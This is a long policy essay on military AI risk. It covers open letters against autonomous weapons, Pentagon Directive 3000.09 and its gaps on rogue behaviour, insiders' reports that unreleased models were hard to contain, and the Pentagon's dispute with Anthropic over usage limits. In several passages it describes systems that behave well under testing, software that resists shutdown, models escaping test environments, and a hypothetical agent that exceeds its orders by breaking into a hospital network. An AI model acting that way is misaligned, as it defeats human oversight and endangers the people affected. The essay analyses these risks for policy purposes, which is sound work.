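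Finally, the letters claim that the weapons will make killing easier and wars faster. The best objection is that accurate weapons spare civilians. Horowitz compares today's guided weapons with the area bombing of the Second World War. He says that if an autonomous weapon hits a specific target more reliably than an 18-year-old on his fifth cigarette, it seems the better weapon. This is persuasive as long as the target is legitimate. But the 2015 letter's worst cases are assassinations and the killing of a particular ethnic group, which more accurate weapons would make easier. The letter concedes that machines can save the lives of their owner's soldiers, but predicts that leaders will go to war more readily as a result.

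If commanders insist on approving each attack, their side may lose to one that does not wait for approval. Both sides might therefore stop requiring human approval, even if both would prefer a slower war.

Unlike the takeover argument, the argument in the two letters depends on military systems, at least at first, because somebody has to develop the weapons and produce them in large numbers. Later, a warlord with a stockpile could use them. The argument does not require rogue behaviour, and most of the harm in the letters involves no loss of control in any of the usual meanings, because the drones strike the people their owner wants dead. The exception is the hacked weapons in the 2017 letter, where an outsider takes control. Rules about testing and off switches would do little to prevent the other harms, because a dictator would not want to switch the weapons off. Treaties and export controls,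 which diplomats usually handle, would be more relevant.

The two dangers are still connected, because a country in a race has a reason to use machines it does not fully trust. Hegseth said in the same speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means the match between an AI system's aims and those of the people it is supposed to serve, so he may have been judging the central worry of the takeover argument less serious than falling behind. But he also complained about models that "won't allow you to fight wars", so he may have meant something milder, such as a chatbot refusing a lawful order.

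### Horowitz on drone swarms and commanders

When Schneider raised the prospect of a rogue drone swarm, Horowitz said he was not very worried about one in the American forces. He argued that militaries tend to be conservative about weapons because an unreliable weapon may get its own users killed. They test weapons before fielding them, and it is hard to work out how to test a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for such a use. He doubted that a weapon running on one would pass the Pentagon's review. A human would also have to activate a swarm and would be accountable for the result. He acknowledged that some other militaries might be less careful.

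Horowitz's argument is a good reason not to expect the Pentagon to field a swarm that often attacks the wrong things, but it is less reassuring about rogue behaviour. A commander's fear of punishment doesn't affect the software. Testing finds only the faults that show up in tests, and the takeover argument is about systems that behave well while people are watching. However, today's drones are nowhere near capable of such deception, and Horowitz was not answering Hawking.

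His confidence in military caution may also be too high for 2026. In January, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing and contracting would count as "operational risks", and he set up a team that could waive any requirement not written into law. His speech probably changes the incentives of the officials who decide how long testing lasts, though it does not change those of an officer whose life depends on the weapon.

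Horowitz also pointed out that an effective autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so a model, such as a chatbot, that runs only in a remote data centre cannot steer it. Horowitz agrees, however, that cloud-based models can help to plan and direct operations.

Horowitz sees a greater danger in automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, than in machines with aims of their own. He fears that senior leaders who know little about AI will let it guide their decisions. He gives the example of the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines intelligence for senior commanders and may give them increasingly specific recommendations. Soldiers in the field have procedures, training and incentives that discourage automation bias, but these do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

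His position has a practical advantage over the takeover argument because an institution can act on automation bias now. It could train its generals, or give them exercises in which the dashboard is sometimes wrong. If he is right, however, those who most need the training have the authority to skip it. Following his advice would also make an armed force somewhat safer from a takeover, since commanders who were used to checking would be harder for a rogue system to mislead.

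### Fears inside the AI companies

By late 2026, some of the most worried people were the people building the models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources for Axios and reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think this can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

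These employees' warnings do not look much like advertising, although sceptics often suspect that companies describe their products as frightening to make them sound powerful. Several employees complained that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and the measures under discussion would cost their employers money. A better reason for caution is that worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Mills's report is therefore good evidence that the fear is serious and fairly widespread inside the companies, but poor evidence of how likely a takeover is.

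OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Altman has also publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, which is more specific than the one-sentence statement Altman signed in 2023.

One idea under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is correct if the danger is a model that breaks out of a test. Holding a model back from the public also might not keep it from the armed forces, because Trump's June memorandum orders that national security staff get prompt access to the leading models.

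### Musk as a military supplier

Musk has kept warning of a takeover while becoming one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*, he said that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted a future like *Star Trek* instead of *The Terminator*. In January he had used *Star Trek* to describe the goal of his rocket company, SpaceX, telling the audience at Hegseth's speech that it wanted to "make Star Trek real".

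In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Musk's AI company, xAI, along with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Hegseth then announced at SpaceX that xAI's model Grok would join the Pentagon's generative AI platform. By June 2026 Grok was part of Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme. In a sworn statement described in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That figure covers all of Maven, so it does not show how many strikes involved Grok. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was defending the power supply of an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit.

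Grok's work in Maven does not clearly contradict the letters that Musk signed, since officers may still choose the targets. A Pentagon contest for drone swarms comes closer to what the signatories opposed. SpaceX and xAI are among the few companies selected for the $100 million competition, according to Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. Competitors are to develop software that turns spoken commands into instructions for many drones, which could then pursue a target autonomously. Later stages cover sharing information about targets and, in the Pentagon's words, "launch to termination".

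OpenAI, which is also involved in the contest, planned only to translate commanders' instructions, while sources told Manson that Musk's companies would work on the whole project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

Whether Musk has broken his word depends on who selects the targets. The 2015 letter opposed offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, so a swarm that attacks only the targets an officer has named might be consistent with it. If the drones choose their own targets after a general order, the work is hard to reconcile with the letter and even harder with the 2018 pledge, which ruled out even supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Musk's companies did not answer Manson's request for comment.

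Musk's position on takeover is more consistent. "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe," he said, according to The Decoder. He evidently still believes in the danger but thinks the answer is to build the machines himself. Other developers reason similarly. The researcher quoted by Fortune said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If each developer believes that it is the responsible one, none has a reason to stop. Even perfectly safe robots, in Musk's sense, would not resolve the arms-race argument, because their owners could still order them to kill.

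Musk now has a say in which weapons the United States develops. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth named Musk, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, reports that they will look for "capabilities we must master" and that Musk's and Luckey's companies both have large Pentagon contracts. Public and classified versions of their findings are due in late January 2027.

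## The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Horowitz doubts that a weapon running on a large language model would pass the Pentagon's review. The rules for that review are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an order from the Department of Defense's leaders to its staff. The leaders can change it without asking Congress because it is not a law. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version on 21 November 2012. In 2017 officials updated its office titles and references but did not change its substance. A new version took effect on 25 January 2023.

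The directive's purpose has hardly changed since 2012. It assigns responsibilities for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It does not mention machines with aims of their own.

The Pentagon presented the 2023 revision as modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article for the department's news service, reported that the core was unchanged. Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon releases long awaited refresh policy autonomy weapon systems*. That is fair to the document as a whole, but some of the small changes affect which kinds of lost control the directive covers.

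### Failures and unintended engagements

Both versions define a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. The 2023 version lists possible causes: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors, enemy cyberattacks or supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys, other enemy countermeasures, and unanticipated battlefield situations.

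About half of these causes are enemy actions, and none involves a weapon pursuing an aim nobody gave it. Rogue behaviour would still count as a failure, because the list is open-ended and a weapon that ignored a recall order would plainly not be performing as intended. But an engineer who used the list to plan tests would have no reason to look for it.

The directive addresses failures because they can lead to unintended engagements. In 2012 that term meant a use of force that harmed people or damaged objects the operators had not meant to target. The 2023 definition no longer requires damage, so it also covers a missile that chases an airliner and misses. Both definitions include unacceptable collateral damage, so a drone strike that destroys the intended tank is still an unintended engagement if the blast kills more bystanders than the law of war or the commander's intent allows.

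The 2023 text also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department doesn't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which would require never firing. This standard is sensible for a gun that misidentifies one target in ten thousand, because its owner can weigh those errors against the missiles it stops. It is much less useful for a danger like AI takeover, where the first failure might be permanent.

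### Testing and stopping a weapon

Before a weapon enters service, engineers must check that its hardware and software meet their specifications and suit the job. Testers then try the weapon during development and again in realistic operational conditions, against opponents who adapt. In 2012 these checks and tests had to "ensure" that the weapon worked as anticipated, but since 2023 they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording is more accurate because no set of tests can cover every battlefield.

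Both versions also require an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things a system does that nobody designed it to do. The 2012 text limited this to behaviour resulting from the effects of complex operational environments. The 2023 text has no such limit, so it can also cover odd behaviour that arises inside a trained model. This requirement is probably the directive's best basis for testing whether a system goes rogue. A tester could cite it to justify an experiment in which a weapon's software has a reason to ignore a stop order, but nothing requires the tester to run that experiment.

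The 2023 version adds requirements for AI. Testers must confirm that people can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Before fielding the weapon, the department must show that it can correct unintended behaviour in time. If engineers change the software, they must check that its critical safety features still work. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. The director of operational test and evaluation, whose office Hegseth has since cut, approves the operational test plans for major programmes.

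The 2012 rules also required a weapon to keep its engagements within a period of time consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and the 2023 version added a geographic area and other relevant constraints. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for twenty minutes, and strong wind carries it over a ridge after ten. The drone is within its time limit but outside its area, so under the 2023 rule it must break off or get further input from its operator. In practice, the drone's own software would often have to detect the problem and stop the attack, which works well if the fault is in the engine or target recognition but fails if it is in the navigation system.

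The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and show clearly what the person has to do and what the system will do by itself. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The 2023 text also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which is a demanding requirement for the opaque deep-learning systems that worried Scharre. The word "appropriate" softens this requirement by leaving open how much explanation is enough.

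These rules don't guarantee that a person can stop a weapon during an attack. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon lets a person step in before it does unacceptable damage, but other autonomous weapons don't have to. The directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It doesn't specify how anyone would do this to a munition with no data link, which might have to be limited by a timer or a small fuel tank instead.

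### How "loss of control" disappeared from the text

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control" eleven times. In three cases the phrase continues "to unauthorized parties", meaning that an outsider takes control. The other eight say only "loss of control of the system", which could in principle describe a system that nobody controls.

The shorter phrase is probably shorthand. It appears only in the annexes, and the annex on testing refers back to the policy paragraph, which has the full wording. But the annex for senior reviewers has only the shorter phrase, so a reviewer could reasonably have asked whether a weapon might stop obeying anyone at all.

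The 2023 version drops the phrase. Officials must now consider unintended engagements and "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader in that it covers an enemy who jams a drone's navigation without controlling it, but narrower in that it excludes a system that escapes control by itself, since no unauthorised party is involved. Horowitz described the changes as minor clarifications, which suggests that his team thought the new wording expressed the original meaning more exactly. If so, the directive never dealt with loss of control in the sense AI researchers usually mean.

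The revision also changed "human operator" to "operator". This is less alarming than it looks, because both versions define an operator as a person.

### The senior review

Most weapons go through the Pentagon's ordinary process for buying equipment. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three of its most senior officials, at two separate points:

1. The organisation that wants the weapon works out whether it needs the review. It can consult a working group that the 2023 directive created, with members from the policy, buying, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff.
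2. If the weapon needs the review, the organisation sends a request to the under secretary for policy, through the office for emerging capabilities.
3. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They check the test results, the training and a completed legal review.
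5. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the old approval no longer fits, the weapon needs both approvals again.

The timing of the first approval is useful because a programme that has already spent billions is hard to stop. The reviewers must also verify that the system's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The 2012 list did not include this requirement.

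The 2023 directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on board against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by selecting only materiel;
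- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

The exemption for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels was new in 2023. It follows from the growing use of such craft. One reason for exempting defensive guns is that there are only seconds to stop a missile and a delay could kill the crew, but that reason is weaker when there is no crew aboard.

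The 2023 revision also dropped a rule about drones that lose their radio link. In 2012 the department required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to pick new targets if communications failed. However, a drone designed to choose its own targets when its link fails would have an autonomous mode, so it would need the senior review.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The 2012 wording suggests that three officials had to request the waiver together, whereas any one of four can do so now. The older text also barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review. The current text omits that sentence, but the waiver covers only the senior review, and a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to obtain a legal review of every such weapon. The testing rules also still apply, but under a waiver no senior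 official has to confirm that the tests went well before the weapon enters service.

Little is known about how the review works in practice. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and the department was not saying whether any had needed it since the revision. By that account, the procedure went unused for more than six years. Perhaps nobody in the Pentagon wanted to build such a weapon. Programme managers may also have designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions, in which case the review requirement restrained them even though no review took place. More worryingly, some may have described an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous, which is possible because the organisation that wants the weapon is the first to judge what it is.

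### Three weapons in the review

The Phalanx, the ship's defensive gun, is autonomous in its automatic mode because it selects its own targets. But it doesn't need the senior review, because an operator can stop it, it protects a ship with a crew, and its targets are missiles. The navy must still test it and train its operators. If the navy put the same gun on an uncrewed ship, the 2012 rules would have required the three officials to review it, but the 2023 rules would not. If the gun could select swimmers as targets, it would need the review under either version, because a swimmer isn't materiel. A speedboat full of attackers is harder to classify, because the gun would select the boat but kill the people in it.

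If the air force wanted a radar-hunting munition like the Israeli Harpy, it would need both approvals, because the munition selects its own target and attacks rather than defends. The exemption for attacks on materiel would not apply, even though the targets are machines, because it covers only non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

Before development, the officials would need to know how long the munition could search and over what area. They would want to know what it would do if it found nothing, and whether it could confuse an air-defence radar with one at a civilian airport. Before fielding, they would need test results on those points, including results from tests that simulate an enemy trying to lure it with a false signal.

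If an operator chose one radar and launched a missile that could only home in on that radar, the missile would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. The directive also counts missiles whose seekers could lock onto the wrong radar as semi-autonomous, as long as operators follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view. A munition with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes would need the review, because any autonomous mode removes the exemption.

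A swarm that searches a town and selects people to kill would need both approvals too, but the directive does not ban it. The three officials would have to find that commanders could exercise appropriate judgement over it, that it stayed within its limits, and that its design accounted for the risk to civilians. Lawyers would have to find it consistent with the law of war, which forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Recognising surrender is hard for software, so lawyers who reviewed the swarm honestly would probably reject it.

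Different orders for the swarm could change the result, however. Suppose an operator picks out twelve soldiers in a trench and the drones attack only those twelve. They might count as a specific target group, which would make the swarm semi-autonomous and mean that no senior official had to review it. Just Security interprets the directive's examples as ruling out a category as broad as "any hostile soldier", but finds no clear explanation of how narrowly an operator must define a group. Whoever decides how narrow the group must be would therefore also decide whether the review applies.

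### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The central requirement is that all these weapons, even those that skip the senior review, be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The people who use them must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

This rule governs what the design must make possible, and it does not define "appropriate". A commander might study a valley for an hour, confirm that no civilians are there, and release a swarm into it for ten minutes. No one would approve the individual attacks, but the commander would arguably have exercised more judgement than an officer who approves a computer's suggestion every 72 seconds. The standard sensibly allows this. But another commander could release the swarm across a province for two weeks and also claim to have exercised judgement at the start.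 The limits on time and area might not prevent this, because they need only match what the commander intended.

Human Rights Watch called the 2012 directive a positive step but objected that it was temporary, that senior officials could waive its requirements, and that it used ambiguous terms. The first objection no longer applies because the 2023 text, unlike the 2012 one, has no expiry date. The other two still apply, and waivers now seem slightly easier to request. The group wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over weapons.

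The United States says the vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. A ship's gun has seconds to react to a missile, while a drone searching for a parked truck may have an hour. Horowitz similarly told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technologies. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved it, said in a Department of Defense release that the department was committed to using all its weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner".

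The drafters are right that no single rule, such as approval of every shot, would suit both the gun and the drone. But "meaningful human control" is also vague, so replacing the Pentagon's phrase with it would not solve much. The Pentagon could better answer Human Rights Watch by publishing examples of what reviewers had found appropriate and inappropriate, with the details of the weapons removed. Courts often give vague words like "reasonable" a meaning this way, through their decisions over time. The Pentagon has announced no such decisions, so the standard is about as vague to outsiders as it was in 2012.

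Officials also sometimes describe the directive inaccurately. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. It never mentions a loop, and it allows for weapons that work without a human in the loop. The official may have been describing current practice, or may have meant that a person launches the weapon.

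### The update due in September 2026

Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for the update and ordered annual reviews after that. By early December, no updated text was public and the Pentagon had not announced any changes. The department either missed the deadline or issued new rules without publishing them.

Secrecy would depart from past practice, since the department cleared both earlier versions for public release, but it would not be illegal. An expert told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can have such directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without approval from Congress.

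The White House ordered that the update account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities and ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy that AI systems be steerable and controllable. Neither term appears in the 2023 directive. If the update required weapons to meet both standards and be tested for them, it would come closer to addressing rogue behaviour than any earlier version. But the same policy calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official who wanted to deploy a weapon quickly could count the senior review as one.

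In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops, and requested answers by 26 June (Gallego, 2026). He warned that allies might restrict the use of their bases after such an accident, giving enemies a reason to manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing one. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons function as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow termination and resist manipulation. The directive already emphasises the two dangers he fears, unintended engagements and interference by outsiders.

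An update also has to set out the responsibilities of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. Other combatant commands are responsible mainly for using them properly. According to Vincent, the new command's proposed powers include buying equipment. If it bought its own drones without being on the directive's list, it would be unclear who had to test them and submit them for review.

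### The Senate's framework

Congress could settle some of these questions in law. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill contains a framework for autonomous weapons that would require fail-safes, ways for people to intervene, and a repository of failures and near misses. According to NOTUS, the bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, and prohibit the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. Another clause restricts the use of AI in nuclear decisions. The bill does not define human judgment more precisely than the directive does.

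The repository may be the most valuable part. The directive requires the services to collect data on their own systems after testing, but it does not require them to keep a common record of failures. If a navy gun nearly fired on a friendly aircraft because of a software fault, the staff of an army programme that used similar software might never hear of it. Near misses matter because they are more common than accidents and a force can learn from them before anyone dies. A repository could also be where early signs of rogue behaviour first appeared, if the people who filled it in recorded cases of a system resisting correction even when nothing went wrong as a result.

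The requirement for a means of intervention would also go further than the directive, at least if it applied to weapons without an operator on the loop. A strict reading might rule out munitions that deliberately have no data link, unless a timer counted as a means of intervention. Whoever writes the final text would have to settle this, because the lack of a data link also protects these weapons from jamming and hacking.

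The House Armed Services Committee's version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would give fewer details and defer more to the department, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But it would go further on software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the revised directive would have to cover mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". Such a rule could apply to a model that only proposes targets to an officer, even though the model isn't a weapon.

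Leaving the rules to the Pentagon has not kept them current, since the directive went more than ten years between substantial revisions. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at a hearing on the Pentagon's 2027 budget that "this is where we probably lag behind", according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*. The usual argument against putting such rules in a law is that technology changes faster than Congress. Mike Rounds, another Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated six months after it is made. A law could set a few basic duties, such as reporting accidents, and leave technical standards to the directive. Horowitz, who isn't very worried about the update, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference with a law on the centrality of humans in decisions to use force.

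The Senate's framework is not yet law. The House bill has reached the floor, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*. On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was still addressed to the leaders of both chambers' armed services committees. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has since described the bill as almost done. Congress was still working on it in early December, and it was unclear how much of the framework would survive.

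### Which kinds of lost control the rules cover

The directive defines unintended engagements, makes particular offices responsible for preventing them and requires tests for them. It does not mention funding for this work, but that means little because the money comes from budgets. The directive is less thorough about how to respond to an unintended engagement. Operators must know how to deactivate a weapon, but the directive does not specify who orders every similar weapon out of service when one of them attacks the wrong target.

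The rules also aim to stop outsiders from taking control of weapons. Weapons must be protected against tampering, and engineers must test them repeatedly against cyberattacks. Responsibility for this runs from the programme office up to the three senior reviewers.

The directive only partly covers automation bias. It requires clear screens and training in what a system can't do, both of which help, and it lists faulty interaction between people and machines as a cause of failure. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how often operators reject a machine's suggestions, or to test whether they notice a deliberately wrong one. The targeting staff who approve 400 suggestions in a shift may be outside the directive altogether, because their software only recommends targets and another system fires.

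The directive does not name rogue behaviour or make any office responsible for it. Some of its safeguards would still help, particularly the analysis of emergent behaviour and the ability to deactivate a system, but they are designed for a machine that is broken or under attack. Practising the shutdown procedure shows an operator whether the procedure is clear, but does not test whether the software would try to get around it.

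This omission was reasonable for the weapons of 2012, but it is harder to defend now that general-purpose models have broken out of test environments. Those models mostly do office work and write code, which puts them outside Directive 3000.09. If a software agent spread through a military network and kept running despite every order to stop, the directive would not apply to it unless it was part of a weapon.

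## US rules for advanced AI models in military use

Directive 3000.09 does not cover most of the Pentagon's uses of general-purpose models. Those uses fall under ethical principles from 2020, a strategy from January 2026, a presidential memorandum from June 2026 and the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The fiercest argument about these rules in 2026 concerned a company's power over a model that the armed forces depend on. That issue is closer to losing control of a model to an outsider than to a model going rogue.

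### How general-purpose models entered military work

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025 and uses it through partner companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms of use permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

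Staff across the department can now also use Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, includes target recognition and software agents among its examples.

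If an officer tells an agent to find a way into an enemy's air-defence network, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers because they offer an easier route, it has exceeded its orders and may have endangered patients. But the directive excludes cyber tools, so its requirements for senior review, limits on time and area, and analysis of emergent behaviour do not apply. Breaking into computers is also one of the skills a rogue model would need most.

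In the lawsuit, the government did not dispute that a model can depart from the goals of the people who trained it, or that the risk grows when the model acts with little supervision. This comes close to acknowledging that such models can go wrong by themselves, but it is much weaker than a statement of policy, and the point helped the government's lawyers argue that Claude was unpredictable.

### Ethical principles and the January 2026 strategy

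In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive's rule about deactivating systems that show unintended behaviour comes from the governable principle, which also requires people to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The principle applies to office software as well as weapons, so it would cover an agent that keeps ordering fuel after an officer has told it to stop. "Unintended behaviour" is broad enough to include rogue behaviour, but the principle does not require tests of whether a system would resist deactivation.

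The State Department hired a small company outside the Pentagon, Gladstone AI, to study the security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone gave a more direct warning in an action plan it published in 2024, two years before the Pentagon's current strategy. It named two main dangers, weaponisation and loss of control, using the second term as AI researchers do, for a system that its makers can no longer restrain. Gladstone thought that, in the worst case, such systems could threaten humanity with extinction. It proposed a legal limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model, and a new agency to enforce the limit. The State Department did not adopt Gladstone's views as its own, and Congress has passed no such limit.

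Defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued that strategy on 9 January 2026. It describes the military's adoption of AI as a race (Department of War, 2026). A section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to GAO's summary, responsible AI now means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. This section of the strategy limits the restrictions that suppliers can set, unlike the 2020 principles, which cover what the department itself may build and use.

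The strategy also contains a version of Hegseth's sentence at SpaceX about accepting imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the research group LawAI. A written strategy matters more than a speech because officials have to carry it out. The sentence identifies something close to rogue behaviour as a risk that staff should accept. Accepting that risk is reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes drafts a bad memo, since somebody can fix the memo. It is much less reasonable for an agent with access to the department's networks, but the sentence does not distinguish between the two.

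Nobody has publicly revoked the 2020 principles, and GAO still describes responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of implementing them. But by February 2026 the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The council that coordinates the work has no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

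GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four replied that no requirement for their project matched the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, but the answers about monitoring are worrying because people can't deactivate a misbehaving system if they don't notice the problem. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staff shortage. In November it renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office but did not change the office's mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

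### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had begun asking for unrestricted terms before the strategy appeared. In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, it told the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

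In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the possible consequences of a mistake. With weapons, he therefore feared unintended engagements. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The government would have ordered that surveillance, so it would not be a loss of control. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

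Hegseth mainly objected to a company having any say in the matter. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave a more practical reason in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

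A defence official told The Washington Post that Pentagon negotiators had asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had replied that they could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so no commander could sensibly spend any of that time calling a supplier. The Pentagon was right that a limit would be unworkable if it needed exceptions in the middle of a battle. But if Anthropic had already agreed to missile defence, this case was a reason to clarify the wording rather than to drop both limits.

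On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

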